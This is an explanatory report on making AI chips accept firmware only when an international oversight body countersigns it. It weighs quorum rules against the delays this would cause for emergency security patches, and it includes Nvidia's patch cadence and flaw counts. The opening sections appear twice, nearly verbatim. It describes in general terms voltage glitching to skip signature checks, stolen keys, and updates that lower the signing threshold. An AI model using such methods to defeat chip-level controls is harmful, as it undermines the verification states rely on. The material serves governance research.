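# Emergency Security Patches for AI Chips That Need International Countersignature

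## What would countersigning AI chip updates involve?

Countersigning is a proposed safeguard under which an AI chip runs new low-level code only if both the chip's maker and a second party have approved it. The chips are AI accelerators, specialised processors that train and run large AI models. The second party, called the oversight body here, would be an international organisation or a group of states. The idea is part of a wider literature on international agreements about AI. If states agree to limit the size of training runs, for example, the chips themselves could enforce the limit or report on it, and each state would then want some assurance that nobody can secretly rewrite the chips' code. An accelerator that enforces or reports on such rules is called a governed chip.

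Security patches make countersigning harder. Attackers sometimes find flaws in chip code before anyone else does, and fixing those flaws requires new code. A governed chip won't run the new code until it has been approved, and attackers can keep exploiting the flaws in the meantime.

### How a chip decides which code to run

Firmware is low-level code that runs on a chip's own control processors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that Nvidia puts 10 to 40 small control cores on each GPU. Some of these cores make up the GPU System Processor, which can access everything on the chip, including its memory controllers. The network card and the module that manages the server run their own firmware. A driver, by contrast, is software on the host computer that operates the chip, though chipmakers often ship some of the chip's firmware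 in the same package as the driver.

Anyone who controls the host can alter ordinary software, but firmware usually has to pass a check before it runs. The check uses two numbers, a signing key that the chipmaker keeps secret and a public key stored in the chip. The public key can verify signatures but can't create them. To release an update, the chipmaker runs the file through a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and combines the fingerprint with the signing key to produce a signature. When the chip starts up, in a process called secure boot, it computes the firmware's fingerprint, uses the public key to check the signature against it, and refuses to run the firmware if they don't match.

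Companies tend to spread the signing over several keys. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for cars, in which a root key authorises intermediate keys that sign the firmware, and hardened devices hold all the keys. A thief who gets the keys can push malicious firmware with a valid signature to an entire fleet. The same reasoning applies to AI chips, since a signature proves only that somebody used the key, not who or why. Petrie and Aarne explain that an attacker with physical access to a chip can also defeat secure boot by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, and a chip without protection against this may then pass unsigned code. A second signature would presumably not help there, because the attacker is skipping the check rather than forging a signature.

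Old firmware keeps its valid signature after a patch is released, so without further protection an attacker could reload a version with a known security hole. With anti-rollback protection, the chip stores a minimum version number in secure memory and rejects any older firmware. If a hurried emergency patch turns out to be bad after the chip has raised that number, the owner cannot go back to the version that worked. Someone has to write another release, and on a governed chip that release needs its own round of signatures.

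According to Petrie and Aarne, the manufacturer signs updates today. For the accelerator itself, that means Nvidia, AMD or Google signs for its own chips. Several other companies make parts that sit alongside the accelerator, however, and Amazon fits network cards of its own design to its Nvidia racks. A governed rack could easily involve three or four vendors' keys, and an oversight body would have to decide which of them to oversee. The amount of signed code may also grow. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI facilities, would have accelerators check signatures on all the code they execute, including the compiled routines that make up a workload. The organisation running the facility decides whose certificates the accelerators accept. If a treaty defined what needs approval that broadly, the oversight body would be countersigning much more than firmware.

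### Why states might want a second signature

The basic reason for countersigning updates is that whoever can change a chip's firmware can remove the rules it enforces. The simplest such rule is a cap on the number of calculations a chip may perform. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for calculations, memory and network traffic, and that chipmakers could adapt them to enforce a limit set by a licence. He rates this option the weakest against a determined adversary, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware interfaces. If firmware needs only the chipmaker's signature, the chipmaker can remove the cap whenever it wants, and others could get it removed by bribing, hacking or legally compelling the chipmaker.

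Licences run into the same problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip performs certain operations only while it holds a valid licence, and argues that this would give states confidence in each other's compliance. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) argues that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority, so custody of the key is a basic trust assumption rather than an implementation detail. In that design, a programmable layer on the accelerator also sets a ceiling that no licence can exceed. The paper does not cover firmware signing, but its argument seems to apply more strongly there, since anyone who could reprogram the layer could presumably change the ceiling.

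States also have the opposite worry, that someone will use an update to add restrictions. Petrie and Aarne want several parties to approve updates so that no single actor can impose excessive restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most companies in the AI chip supply chain are based in the United States and allied countries, so this is a real concern for buyers elsewhere. A government that depends on imported accelerators has good reason to suspect that a routine update might one day include a location lock. Countersigning would give that government a veto, which it doesn't have now.

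How much a state needs the second signature depends on whether the chip only reports on its use or also blocks forbidden computations. A chip that only reports can include its firmware version, and other states can object if they do not recognise it. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough for that purpose. The second signature matters more for a chip that blocks computations, because a forbidden computation may finish before anyone notices that the rule against it is missing.

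### Counting signatures

The most detailed published design comes from three April 2025 reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small extra chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, monitors what goes in and out, and can issue signed statements about it or enforce a set of rules. The report leaves open who may change those rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

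A quorum here means k of n: out of n authorised signers, any k are enough. The second report, on the technical options, has a short piece of code for checking this, and it is worth going through, because most of the later difficulties are visible in it. The check starts from the firmware file, a bundle of signatures labelled with the signers' names, the list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. Suppose there are five authorised signers, A to E, and k is three. An update arrives carrying six signatures, from B, F, B again, D, A and E, in that order. The chip computes the fingerprint of the file and works through the bundle:

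1. B is on the list and the signature matches. The count is one.
2. F is not on the list. The chip skips it.
3. B has already counted once, so the second signature from B adds nothing.
4. D is on the list, but D signed an earlier draft of the file. The fingerprint is different and the signature fails.
5. A is on the list and the signature matches. The count is two.
6. E is on the list and the signature matches. The count is three, and the chip accepts the update.

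The chip accepted the file without C's signature. If E had been on holiday and hadn't signed either, the chip would have counted only two signatures in the bundle and rejected the file.

In step 4, each signature covers one exact file, so if a reviewer finds a mistake and the chipmaker corrects even one line, every signer has to start again. In an emergency, when engineers revise patches by the hour, a signer who approves early may well have approved a version that has since been replaced. The code also doesn't check how urgent a patch is or what it changes, so it can't distinguish a two-line fix for a memory error from the removal of every rule on the chip.

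The chipmaker also has no special role in the published version. Any three of the five signers can approve an update, so if the chipmaker is one of the five, three of the other four could approve firmware that it never signed. Requiring countersignatures in addition to the chipmaker's own signature would take a slightly different test, which checks for the chipmaker's signature and those of k of the n other signers. Petrie and Aarne allow for more complicated rules like this, including different thresholds for different kinds of update. They also let an update change the list of signers or the threshold itself. This is useful if a state leaves the agreement or loses its key, but dangerous because one bad update with three signatures could reduce the requirement to one for all later updates.

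The arithmetic of the quorum is simple. To push through a bad update, an attacker needs k signers to be fooled, bribed or hacked. To stop a good one, n − k + 1 signers have to refuse or be unavailable. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so every step towards safety on one side costs a step on the other. With five signers:

| Signatures required | Signers who must fail for a bad update to pass | Signers who must refuse or be absent to block a good one |
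|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

### When every approver must sign

An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic configuration in which every approver must sign a firmware update. The approvers would be a small number of major states or blocs, and the factory would load their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Updates would expire after a few months unless the approvers renewed them.

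Aarne and Petrie favor unanimity mainly because it protects against abuse. If any approver can veto, rules change only when there is real agreement about a risk, and no group can use the mechanism to pursue its own politics. More approvers, and more varied ones, strengthen this protection. They also consider a voting system in which states hold different numbers of votes and even large companies might negotiate one. However, a large enough majority could then target one member, for instance by throttling a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, or by pressing a leading AI state to share its technology. Major states would anticipate this and insist on a veto. Aarne and Petrie say a state needs n − k votes for a veto, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number required for approval, but this is one too few. With five votes and a threshold of three, two refusals still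 leave three willing signers.

They give two reasons against requiring unanimity. Agreement takes longer with more approvers, which is a problem when AI develops so quickly. And because every approver must consent to a new restriction, the one most relaxed about risk effectively sets the level of risk for the whole system. They also concede that some states might prefer majority rule as a check on any one state becoming too powerful, provided those states were unsure enough which state it would be used against. Another possibility is to welcome the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everybody and should go ahead only with the consent of all the major parties. They think this is more feasible if the veto covers only chips for research and development, with more limited rules for chips that run existing services.

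The basic configuration treats firmware updates as rule changes, so a fix for an exploited security hole needs the same unanimous consent as a new limit on training. Slow approval is arguably good for rule changes, since everyone has already agreed to the existing rules. But while a security patch awaits approval, attackers can keep exploiting the hole. This seems to me the design's weakest point for emergency patches, although the paper does note that early firmware will have bugs and suggests short expiry periods so that users install patches quickly.

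## What would countersigning AI chip updates involve?

Countersigning is a proposed safeguard under which an AI chip runs new low-level code only if both the chip's maker and a second party have approved it. AI chips, or accelerators, are the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. The second party would be an international organisation or a group of states, referred to here as the oversight body. The idea is part of a wider literature on international agreements about AI. If states agreed to limit the size of training runs, for example, the chips themselves could enforce the limit or report on it, and each state would then want some assurance that nobody could secretly rewrite the chips' code. A governed chip is an accelerator that enforces or reports on such rules.

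Security patches make this harder. Attackers sometimes find flaws in chip code before anyone else does, and fixing a flaw requires new code. A governed chip won't run that code until it has the required approvals, and attackers can keep exploiting the flaw in the meantime.

### How a chip decides which code to run

Firmware is low-level code that runs on a chip's own control processors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that Nvidia puts 10 to 40 small control cores on each GPU. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. The network card and the server's management module run their own firmware. A driver, by contrast, is software on the host computer that operates the chip, though chipmakers often ship some of the chip's firmware in the same package.

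The difference matters because anyone who controls the host can alter ordinary software, while firmware usually has to pass a check. For this check, the chipmaker keeps one number secret, called the signing key, and the chip stores a matching number, called the public key. The public key can verify signatures but can't create them. To release an update, the chipmaker runs the file through a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and combines the fingerprint with the signing key to produce a signature. When the chip starts up, it computes the firmware's fingerprint, uses the public key to check the signature against it, and runs the firmware only if the check passes. Engineers call this secure boot.

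Companies tend to spread the signing over several keys. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for cars, in which a root key authorises intermediate keys, those keys sign the firmware, and the manufacturer keeps them inside hardened devices. Anyone who steals the keys can push malicious firmware with a valid signature to an entire fleet. The same risk applies to AI chips, since a signature proves only that someone used the key, not who used it or why. Secure boot also has a physical weakness. Petrie and Aarne explain that an attacker with physical access to a chip can disturb its voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, and a chip without protection against this may then run unsigned code. A second signature would presumably not help there, because the attacker skips the check.

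Old firmware keeps its valid signature even after a later version fixes a security hole in it, so without further protection an attacker could load the vulnerable version again. Anti-rollback protection prevents this by storing a version number in the chip's secure memory and rejecting firmware older than that number allows. But if a rushed emergency patch turns out to be faulty and the chip has already advanced its version number, the owner cannot go back to the version that worked. Someone has to write another release, and on a governed chip that release needs its own round of signatures.

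According to Petrie and Aarne, the manufacturer signs chip updates today, so Nvidia signs for Nvidia GPUs, AMD for AMD GPUs and Google for its own chips. Other companies make parts that sit alongside the accelerator, however, and Amazon fits its own network cards to its Nvidia racks. A governed rack could therefore easily involve several vendors' keys, and an oversight body would have to decide which of them it cares about. The amount of signed code may also grow. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI facilities, accelerators would check signatures on all the code they execute, including the compiled routines that make up a workload. The facility's operator decides whose certificates to accept. If a treaty defined what needs approval that broadly, the oversight body would be countersigning much more than firmware.

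### Why states might want a second signature

Updates would need a countersignature mainly because whoever can change a chip's firmware can remove the rules it enforces. One such rule could be a cap on the number of calculations a chip may perform. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for calculations, memory and network traffic, and that extra logic could make them enforce a limit written into a licence. Ansari rates this option the weakest against a determined adversary, because the counters exist for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. If only the chipmaker signs the firmware, the chipmaker could remove the cap, and so could anyone who bribes, hacks or legally compels the chipmaker.

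Licensing schemes for AI chips also depend on who holds the signing key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip performs certain operations only while it holds a valid licence, and argues that this would give states confidence in each other's compliance. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) argues that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority, so the design depends on trusting that holder. In that design, a programmable layer on the accelerator also sets a ceiling that no licence can exceed. The argument about licences seems to apply even more strongly to firmware, since anyone who could reprogram the layer could presumably change the ceiling.

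States also have the opposite worry, that somebody will use an update to add rules. Petrie and Aarne want several parties to approve updates so that no single actor can impose excessive restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most of the key companies in the AI chip supply chain are in the United States and allied countries, so this is a real concern for buyers elsewhere. A government that depends on imported accelerators has some reason to suspect that a routine update might one day include a location lock. Countersigning could give that government a veto.

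A state needs the second signature more when a chip blocks forbidden computations than when it only reports on its use. A chip that reports can include which set of rules it is running, and other states can object if they do not recognise it. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough for that purpose. If a chip that blocks computations is missing a rule, a forbidden computation may finish before anyone notices.

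### Counting signatures

The most detailed published design comes from three April 2025 reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small extra chip, the guarantee processor. This chip sits between the accelerator and the outside world, monitors what goes in and out, and can issue signed statements about it or enforce a set of rules. The report leaves open who may change those rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

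A quorum here means k of n: out of n authorised signers, any k are enough. The second report, on technical options, has a short piece of code for checking this, and it is worth going through, because most of the later difficulties are visible in it. The check starts from the firmware file, a bundle of signatures labelled with the signers' names, the list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. Suppose there are five authorised signers, A to E, and k is three. An update arrives carrying six signatures, from B, F, B again, D, A and E, in that order. The chip computes the fingerprint of the file and works through the bundle:

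1. B is on the list and the signature matches. The count is one.
2. F is not on the list, so the chip skips it.
3. B has already counted once, and the second signature from B adds nothing.
4. D is on the list, but D signed an earlier draft of the file. The fingerprint is different and the signature fails.
5. A is on the list and the signature matches. The count is two.
6. E is on the list and the signature matches. The count is three, and the chip accepts the update.

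C never signed, but this made no difference. If E had been unreachable, the chip would have counted only two signatures in the bundle and rejected the file.

Step 4 needs the most attention in an emergency. Each signature covers one exact file, so if a reviewer spots a mistake and the chipmaker corrects a single line, every signer has to start again. A signer who approves early, while engineers are still revising the patch, may well have approved the wrong version. The code also doesn't check how urgent an update is or what it changes, so it treats a two-line fix for a memory error the same as the removal of every rule on the chip.

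The published version also gives the chipmaker no special role. Any three of the five signers can approve an update, so if the chipmaker is one of the five, the others could approve firmware that it never signed. If countersigning means adding signatures to the chipmaker's, the test has to be slightly different, requiring the chipmaker's signature and k of the n others. Petrie and Aarne allow for more complicated rules like this, including different thresholds for different kinds of update. They also let an update change the list of signers or the threshold. This is useful if a state leaves the agreement or loses its key, but otherwise worrying, because one bad update with three signatures could reduce the requirement to one for all later updates.

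The arithmetic of the quorum is simple. To push through a bad update, an attacker has to fool, bribe or hack k signers. To stop a good one, n − k + 1 signers have to refuse or be unavailable. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so every step towards safety on one side costs a step on the other. With five signers:

| Signatures required | Signers who must fail for a bad update to pass | Signers who must refuse or be absent to block a good one |
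|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

### When every approver must sign

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes, in an appendix, a basic configuration in which every approver must sign a firmware update. The approvers would be a small number of major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would load their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Updates would expire after a set period, such as three months, unless enough approvers extended them.

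Their main argument for unanimity is protection against abuse. If any approver can veto, rules change only when there is real agreement about a risk, and no group can use the mechanism to pursue its own politics. More approvers, and more varied ones, make the protection stronger. They do consider the alternative, a voting system in which states hold different numbers of votes and even large companies might negotiate one. The trouble is that a sufficient majority could gang up on one member, for instance by throttling a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, or by pressing a leading AI state to share its technology. Major states would see this coming and hold out for a veto. (The report puts the votes a state needs for a veto at n − k, which is one too few: with five votes and a threshold of three, two refusals still leave three willing signers.)

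The paper gives two reasons against requiring unanimity. Agreement takes longer with more approvers, which is a problem when AI develops so quickly. And because every approver must consent to a new restriction, the one least worried about risk effectively sets the level of risk for the whole system. The paper also concedes that some states might prefer majority rule as a check on any one state becoming too powerful, if they were unsure enough about which state would be checked. Another possibility is to welcome the veto that unanimity gives each party, on the grounds that AI development affects everybody and should go ahead only with the consent of all the major parties. The paper considers this more feasible if the veto covers only chips for research and development, while chips that run existing services follow a more limited set of rules.

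The basic configuration treats firmware updates as rule changes, so a fix for an exploited hole needs the same unanimous consent as a new limit on training. Slow approval is arguably good for rule changes, since everyone has already agreed to the existing rules, but while a security fix waits for approval, attackers can keep exploiting the hole. Aarne and Petrie expect early firmware to have bugs and suggest expiry periods as short as a month so that users install patches quickly, but a patch still needs its signatures before anyone can install it.

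If every approver must sign, losing one approver's key would also be enough to freeze updates. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers a similar risk, in which an attacker destroys all the keys that issue licences for chips and the chips stop permanently. The paper recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the keys in different locations.

### Two ways to get it wrong

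Any approval procedure can leave a security hole open during review, and it can approve an update that weakens the rules or contains a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it. The table above shows a crude version of the tradeoff between these errors. Longer reviews and higher approval thresholds catch more bad updates but also leave more holes open.

On a governed chip, an unpatched flaw can threaten the agreement as well as the chip's security, because the flaw may let a state evade the agreement's rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw it can quickly exploit on a very large number of chips, then blocks updates by withholding its signature. The rules would then bind every state but that one. If every state must sign, it could do this without allies, and it could claim that its experts were still reviewing the patch. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility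 might lead key states to reject an agreement that enforces rules on the chip.

Their simple model of two rival blocs sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of winning an unrestricted AI race at W. If p is the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both, and q is the chance that the bloc that breaks the agreement first goes on to win, then each bloc does better by keeping the agreement as long as W × (1 − p) × q is less than 1. With W at 1.5 and p at 10%, q has to stay below about 0.74. A firmware flaw that one side knows about and the other cannot patch raises q. They more or less admit that the inputs are guesses, and the limit on q changes a lot with them. With W at 2 and p still at 10%, it drops to about 0.56. But such a flaw makes breaking the agreement more attractive whatever the values of W and p, and they take this as one reason to prefer agreements that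 only verify what chips do.

The second error is harder to undo. Once chips have installed a bad update, anti-rollback protection may prevent their owners from reinstalling the previous version. If the update has also changed the list of signers, the honest approvers may be unable to issue a replacement.

A countersigned patch fixes a flaw only once it is installed. Aarne and Petrie point out that if updates are voluntary, nobody can force users to fix security flaws in the original firmware. Where anti-rollback is in place, a state could also wait to install new rules until the others had done so, and for a while be the only one able to break the new rules.

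### Where countersigning stands in 2026

No AI chip in use is known to require a countersignature from an international body or a group of states. No known law or pilot gives such a body authority to sign accelerator firmware, though a draft bill or private arrangement could exist with little public record.

The proposals mostly skip this question. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposed AI agreements into categories. Four of the eight include kill-switches, four would have an authority approve training runs in advance, and three include offline licensing through firmware. Strangely, no category covers approving the firmware that all of these would depend on. The paper merges similar policies, so a passing mention could have been folded into another category, and the guarantees reports are not among the eight.

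Petrie's off-switch proposal would require several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys that authorise chips, as a defence against theft. He leaves the question of who decides outside his scope, but mentions domestic regulators and treaty members as options.

There is little international agreement on AI chips to which a countersignature requirement could be added. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would track AI chips and verify their use, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. Ansari places international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage" and finds that they rely on mechanisms nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need. For on-chip metering, he cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to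 develop it, and that it would take another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Petrie and Aarne give a similar estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts work, for new accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Their own design exists only as a prototype that measures power consumption.

A firmware update could add a cruder countersignature check to existing chips much sooner. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to make current accelerators require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, and a check for a second signature could presumably be added the same way. The check would be weak because the chipmaker would have to write it and, unless the lowest level of secure boot also required the second signature, could remove it in a later release with only its own signature.

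## How often do AI chip makers release firmware and driver updates?

An oversight body would have to countersign firmware about as fast as the chipmaker releases it. Nvidia publishes the clearest timetable. Since 2019 it has sorted its drivers for data-centre GPUs into branches, which are versions of the same software that it maintains in parallel. Its *Driver Lifecycle* describes how often each type of branch comes out and how long Nvidia supports it.

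A new feature branch comes out about once a quarter, for early adopters of new functions, and has no support period. Production branches come out twice a year, and Nvidia releases bug and security fixes for each one every quarter for a year. A long-term support branch is a production branch that Nvidia maintains for three years, and every hardware generation gets at least one. Nvidia is less clear about how often it fixes these branches. It offers bug fixes and critical security updates "on a reasonable effort basis" for all three years, but its summary table lists quarterly releases for only one. Presumably fixes arrive quarterly in the first year and as needed after that, which makes it harder to plan reviews of the older branches.

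Nvidia has been patching about three driver branches at a time. For October 2025, heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists fixed Linux versions in R580, R570 and R535. ASCII.jp reports that the May 2026 data-centre fixes were in R595, R580 and R535, and OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation, told its security contacts about the same three branches. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists the fixed Windows versions by the end of September as 616.56, 610.88 and 582.78, which belong to R615, R610 and R580. Only R580 is in all three lists, so a reviewer would repeatedly have to check unfamiliar code.

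Nvidia's driver version 582.78 is a security-only release for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, three older GPU generations that no longer get ordinary gaming updates. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to keep releasing security updates for them through 2028. Governed chips will age in the same way, so an oversight body could be countersigning updates for hardware that frontier developers stopped using years earlier.

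### What a release contains

A driver release is a set of packages. In May there were six for data-centre cards, a Windows and a Linux version for each of the three branches. Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU, adds more because it needs a manager on the host and a guest driver inside each virtual machine. The most severe of the May flaws was CVE-2026-24187 (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws), which TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes as a memory error rated 8.8 out of 10. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists affected virtual GPU managers in all three branches and affected guest drivers. So one memory error in the Linux driver also meant new versions of the virtual GPU software.

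An oversight body wouldn't need to sign all of these updates, since the chips in the proposed designs check countersignatures on firmware, not drivers. But on recent data-centre GPUs, the driver package includes the firmware for the GPU System Processor, and the driver loads it at start-up. Nvidia expects the driver and this firmware to come from the same release, so holding back the firmware would probably hold back the driver's fixes too.

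This makes the public flaw counts hard to use. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) lists the driver flaws that Nvidia announced in September, including some in the kernel-mode layer (the part of the driver with the deepest access to the host) and some in firmware. It doesn't give a number for each, so readers can't tell how many of the fixes would have needed a countersignature.

Other firmware ships separately, with its own bulletins and download page. A baseboard management controller is a small computer that lets administrators monitor and restart a server remotely. Nvidia's HGX boards, which carry several GPUs, have a similar controller. On 4 March 2025, Nvidia published a bulletin for that controller's firmware on its eight-GPU Hopper boards. Nvidia's September *Security Bulletin* (2025) covers both kinds of controller. Another bulletin, which the database Vulners dates to 2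 September 2025, covers LS10, the switch chip that connects GPUs to each other, and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up code.

An agreement would almost certainly have to cover the VBIOS, because it runs before the driver loads anything. The switch firmware may also matter if the agreement limits how many chips can work together. The case for covering the management controllers is less clear, and leaving them out would save the signers some work.

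### Four bulletins in twelve months

Nvidia announces GPU driver flaws in batches, and four of these bulletins came out between October 2025 and September 2026.

| Bulletin | Days since the previous one | Flaws in the driver | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | – | unclear | at least 6 |
| 28 January 2026 | 111 | unclear | at least 5 |
| 19 May 2026 | 111 | 13 | 15 |
| 30 September 2026 | 134 | 98 | 114 |

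The first two counts are minimums. An unofficial copy of Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October lists six flaws. The same site's copy of Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2026) for January lists two, but GCVE lists four, and Dell's *DSA-2026-015*, a notice for owners of Dell computers, adds a fifth. The October copy may well be incomplete too.

The count for May depends on who was counting. ASCII.jp lists 13, TechRadar reported 14, and Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) itemises 15, of which 13 are in the driver and two in the virtual GPU manager. The 15 is the figure to set beside September's 114, since both include the virtual GPU software. (ASCII.jp also dates the bulletin to 18 May, a day earlier than Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2026) for that month.)

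DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan eski ekran kartlarına kritik güncelleme* lists 114 flaws for September, 98 in Nvidia's driver and 16 in its virtual GPU software. It rates one critical, 76 high and 37 medium. Security NEXT lists 63 high and 35 medium flaws for the driver, which leaves one critical, 13 high and two medium for the virtual GPU software. The critical flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10, is in the virtual GPU manager for Linux.

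Driver flaws rose about sevenfold from one bulletin to the next, and virtual GPU flaws eightfold. Nvidia doesn't seem to have given a reason in public. Disclosures also rose across the software industry over the same period, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August by Google's count, as reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. But industry totals can't explain why Nvidia's bulletin grew so much faster.

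September accounts for about four fifths of the flaws in the table. An oversight body with only enough reviewers for a bulletin like May's would have been badly understaffed in September, unless review time hardly depends on the number of fixes.

The bulletins came 16 to 19 weeks apart, rather than the 13 weeks of a quarterly schedule. Nvidia may still have released its updates on time, because a scheduled release may contain only ordinary bug fixes. For example, GCVE's list of affected versions includes a March 2026 release, which falls between two bulletins.

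Fixes can also come out before the bulletin that explains them. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* dates Windows driver version 596.36, which has the May fixes, to 28 April, about three weeks before the announcement. That date is for the consumer driver, but ASCII.jp gives the same version number for data-centre cards. If the firmware in that package had needed countersignatures, the signers would have had to finish in April, before the flaws were announced.

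Nvidia seems to have published no further GPU driver bulletins by the end of November 2026. It moved its bulletins to GitHub on 1 October, in machine-readable formats. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) covers a 24 November bulletin on ten flaws, one of them critical, but that bulletin concerns Jetson and IGX, Nvidia's small computers for robots and industrial equipment. At the previous year's pace, the next GPU driver bulletin would come in January 2027 or later.

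### AMD, Google and Amazon

Comparable dates for AMD's data-centre accelerators are hard to find. AMD often releases consumer drivers, which it numbers by year and month. Hardwareluxx's *Neue Treiber von AMD und NVIDIA* describes version 26.11.1, from November 2026, and mentions 26.9.1. These releases are weak evidence of how often AMD updates its data-centre chips, which use different software.

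Even less is public about how often Google and Amazon update their accelerators, which they design largely for their own data centres. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Google researchers say that big cloud providers routinely fix flaws found by AI without requesting CVE numbers, which they tend to reserve for software that customers run themselves. The researchers were describing cloud software in general, but if Google and Amazon treat accelerator firmware the same way, outsiders have no public record from which to count releases or flaws.

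Nvidia may publish many flaws partly because it sells its chips to others and has to tell them what to install. An agreement covering all the major accelerators couldn't rely on public bulletins for planning, so it would need to require each company to report its release schedule. Countersignature would be a much bigger change for a company that updates its own machines without telling anyone than it would be for Nvidia.

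### Fixes outside the schedule

Chipmakers also release hotfixes, small updates that can't wait for the next scheduled version. For example, in November 2026 some Windows users found that Nvidia's consumer driver kept rewriting a log file, in the worst reports at 30 GB an hour, which wears out solid-state drives. Nvidia released hotfix 621.35 on 20 November. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA GeForce Hotfix Driver 621.35 Addresses Bug Causing Excessive SSD Writes* explains that Nvidia added only that fix to the previous version, 621.24, and released the hotfix as an optional beta without Microsoft's usual driver certification. The certified version was to follow.

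The hotfix didn't fully solve the problem. Nvidia fixed it in version 621.40, but users then reported black screens and flickering. A week later Nvidia released 621.47. Hardwareluxx's *Neuer Game-Ready- und Studio-Treiber* says it was unclear from the release notes whether that version fixed the new faults.

The log file is unrelated to a GPU's firmware, so this fix wouldn't have needed a countersignature on a governed chip. It still shows how a hurried fix can go, since the first attempt was incomplete and the second may have had side effects. If it had been a firmware fix, each attempt would have been a new file needing new signatures. Some users also avoided the log problem by going back to version 621.01, at the risk of video freezes that later versions had fixed. Firmware with anti-rollback protection might have blocked that downgrade.

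Nvidia's consumer and enterprise driver releases are connected. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA-Treiber 621.14* reports that when Nvidia released driver 621.14 from the R620 branch in November, it published an enterprise driver with the same number on the same day. The release also included a certified version of a fix from an earlier hotfix, so Nvidia is used to issuing a fix first and certifying it afterwards. The documented schedule for data-centre drivers doesn't mention hotfixes, and how often Nvidia sends urgent fixes privately to large customers isn't public.

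### A signing calendar

Suppose Nvidia updates each of three supported driver branches every quarter, for a total of 12 releases a year. If the oversight body takes 30 days to review each release, one team would need 360 days, nearly the whole year. If it reviews the three branches together, it would need four 30-day reviews, or 120 days.

The 30 days is an assumption, since no oversight body has ever done this job. The nearest thing to a real figure comes from *January 2026* (2026) by Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering software and checks that it works with particular drivers. By 10 February, 13 days after Nvidia's bulletin, the company had certified its workstations with a driver containing the January fixes. Looking for a hidden weakness in firmware is harder than checking compatibility, so 13 days is probably optimistic for an oversight body.

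Separate firmware packages would require additional reviews. The 2025 bulletins for management controllers, VBIOS and switch chips would have added three, if one were enough for each.

| What the oversight body reviews | Reviews a year | Review-days at 30 days each | Review-days at 13 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three driver branches, separately | 12 | 360 | 156 |
| Three driver branches, together | 4 | 120 | 52 |
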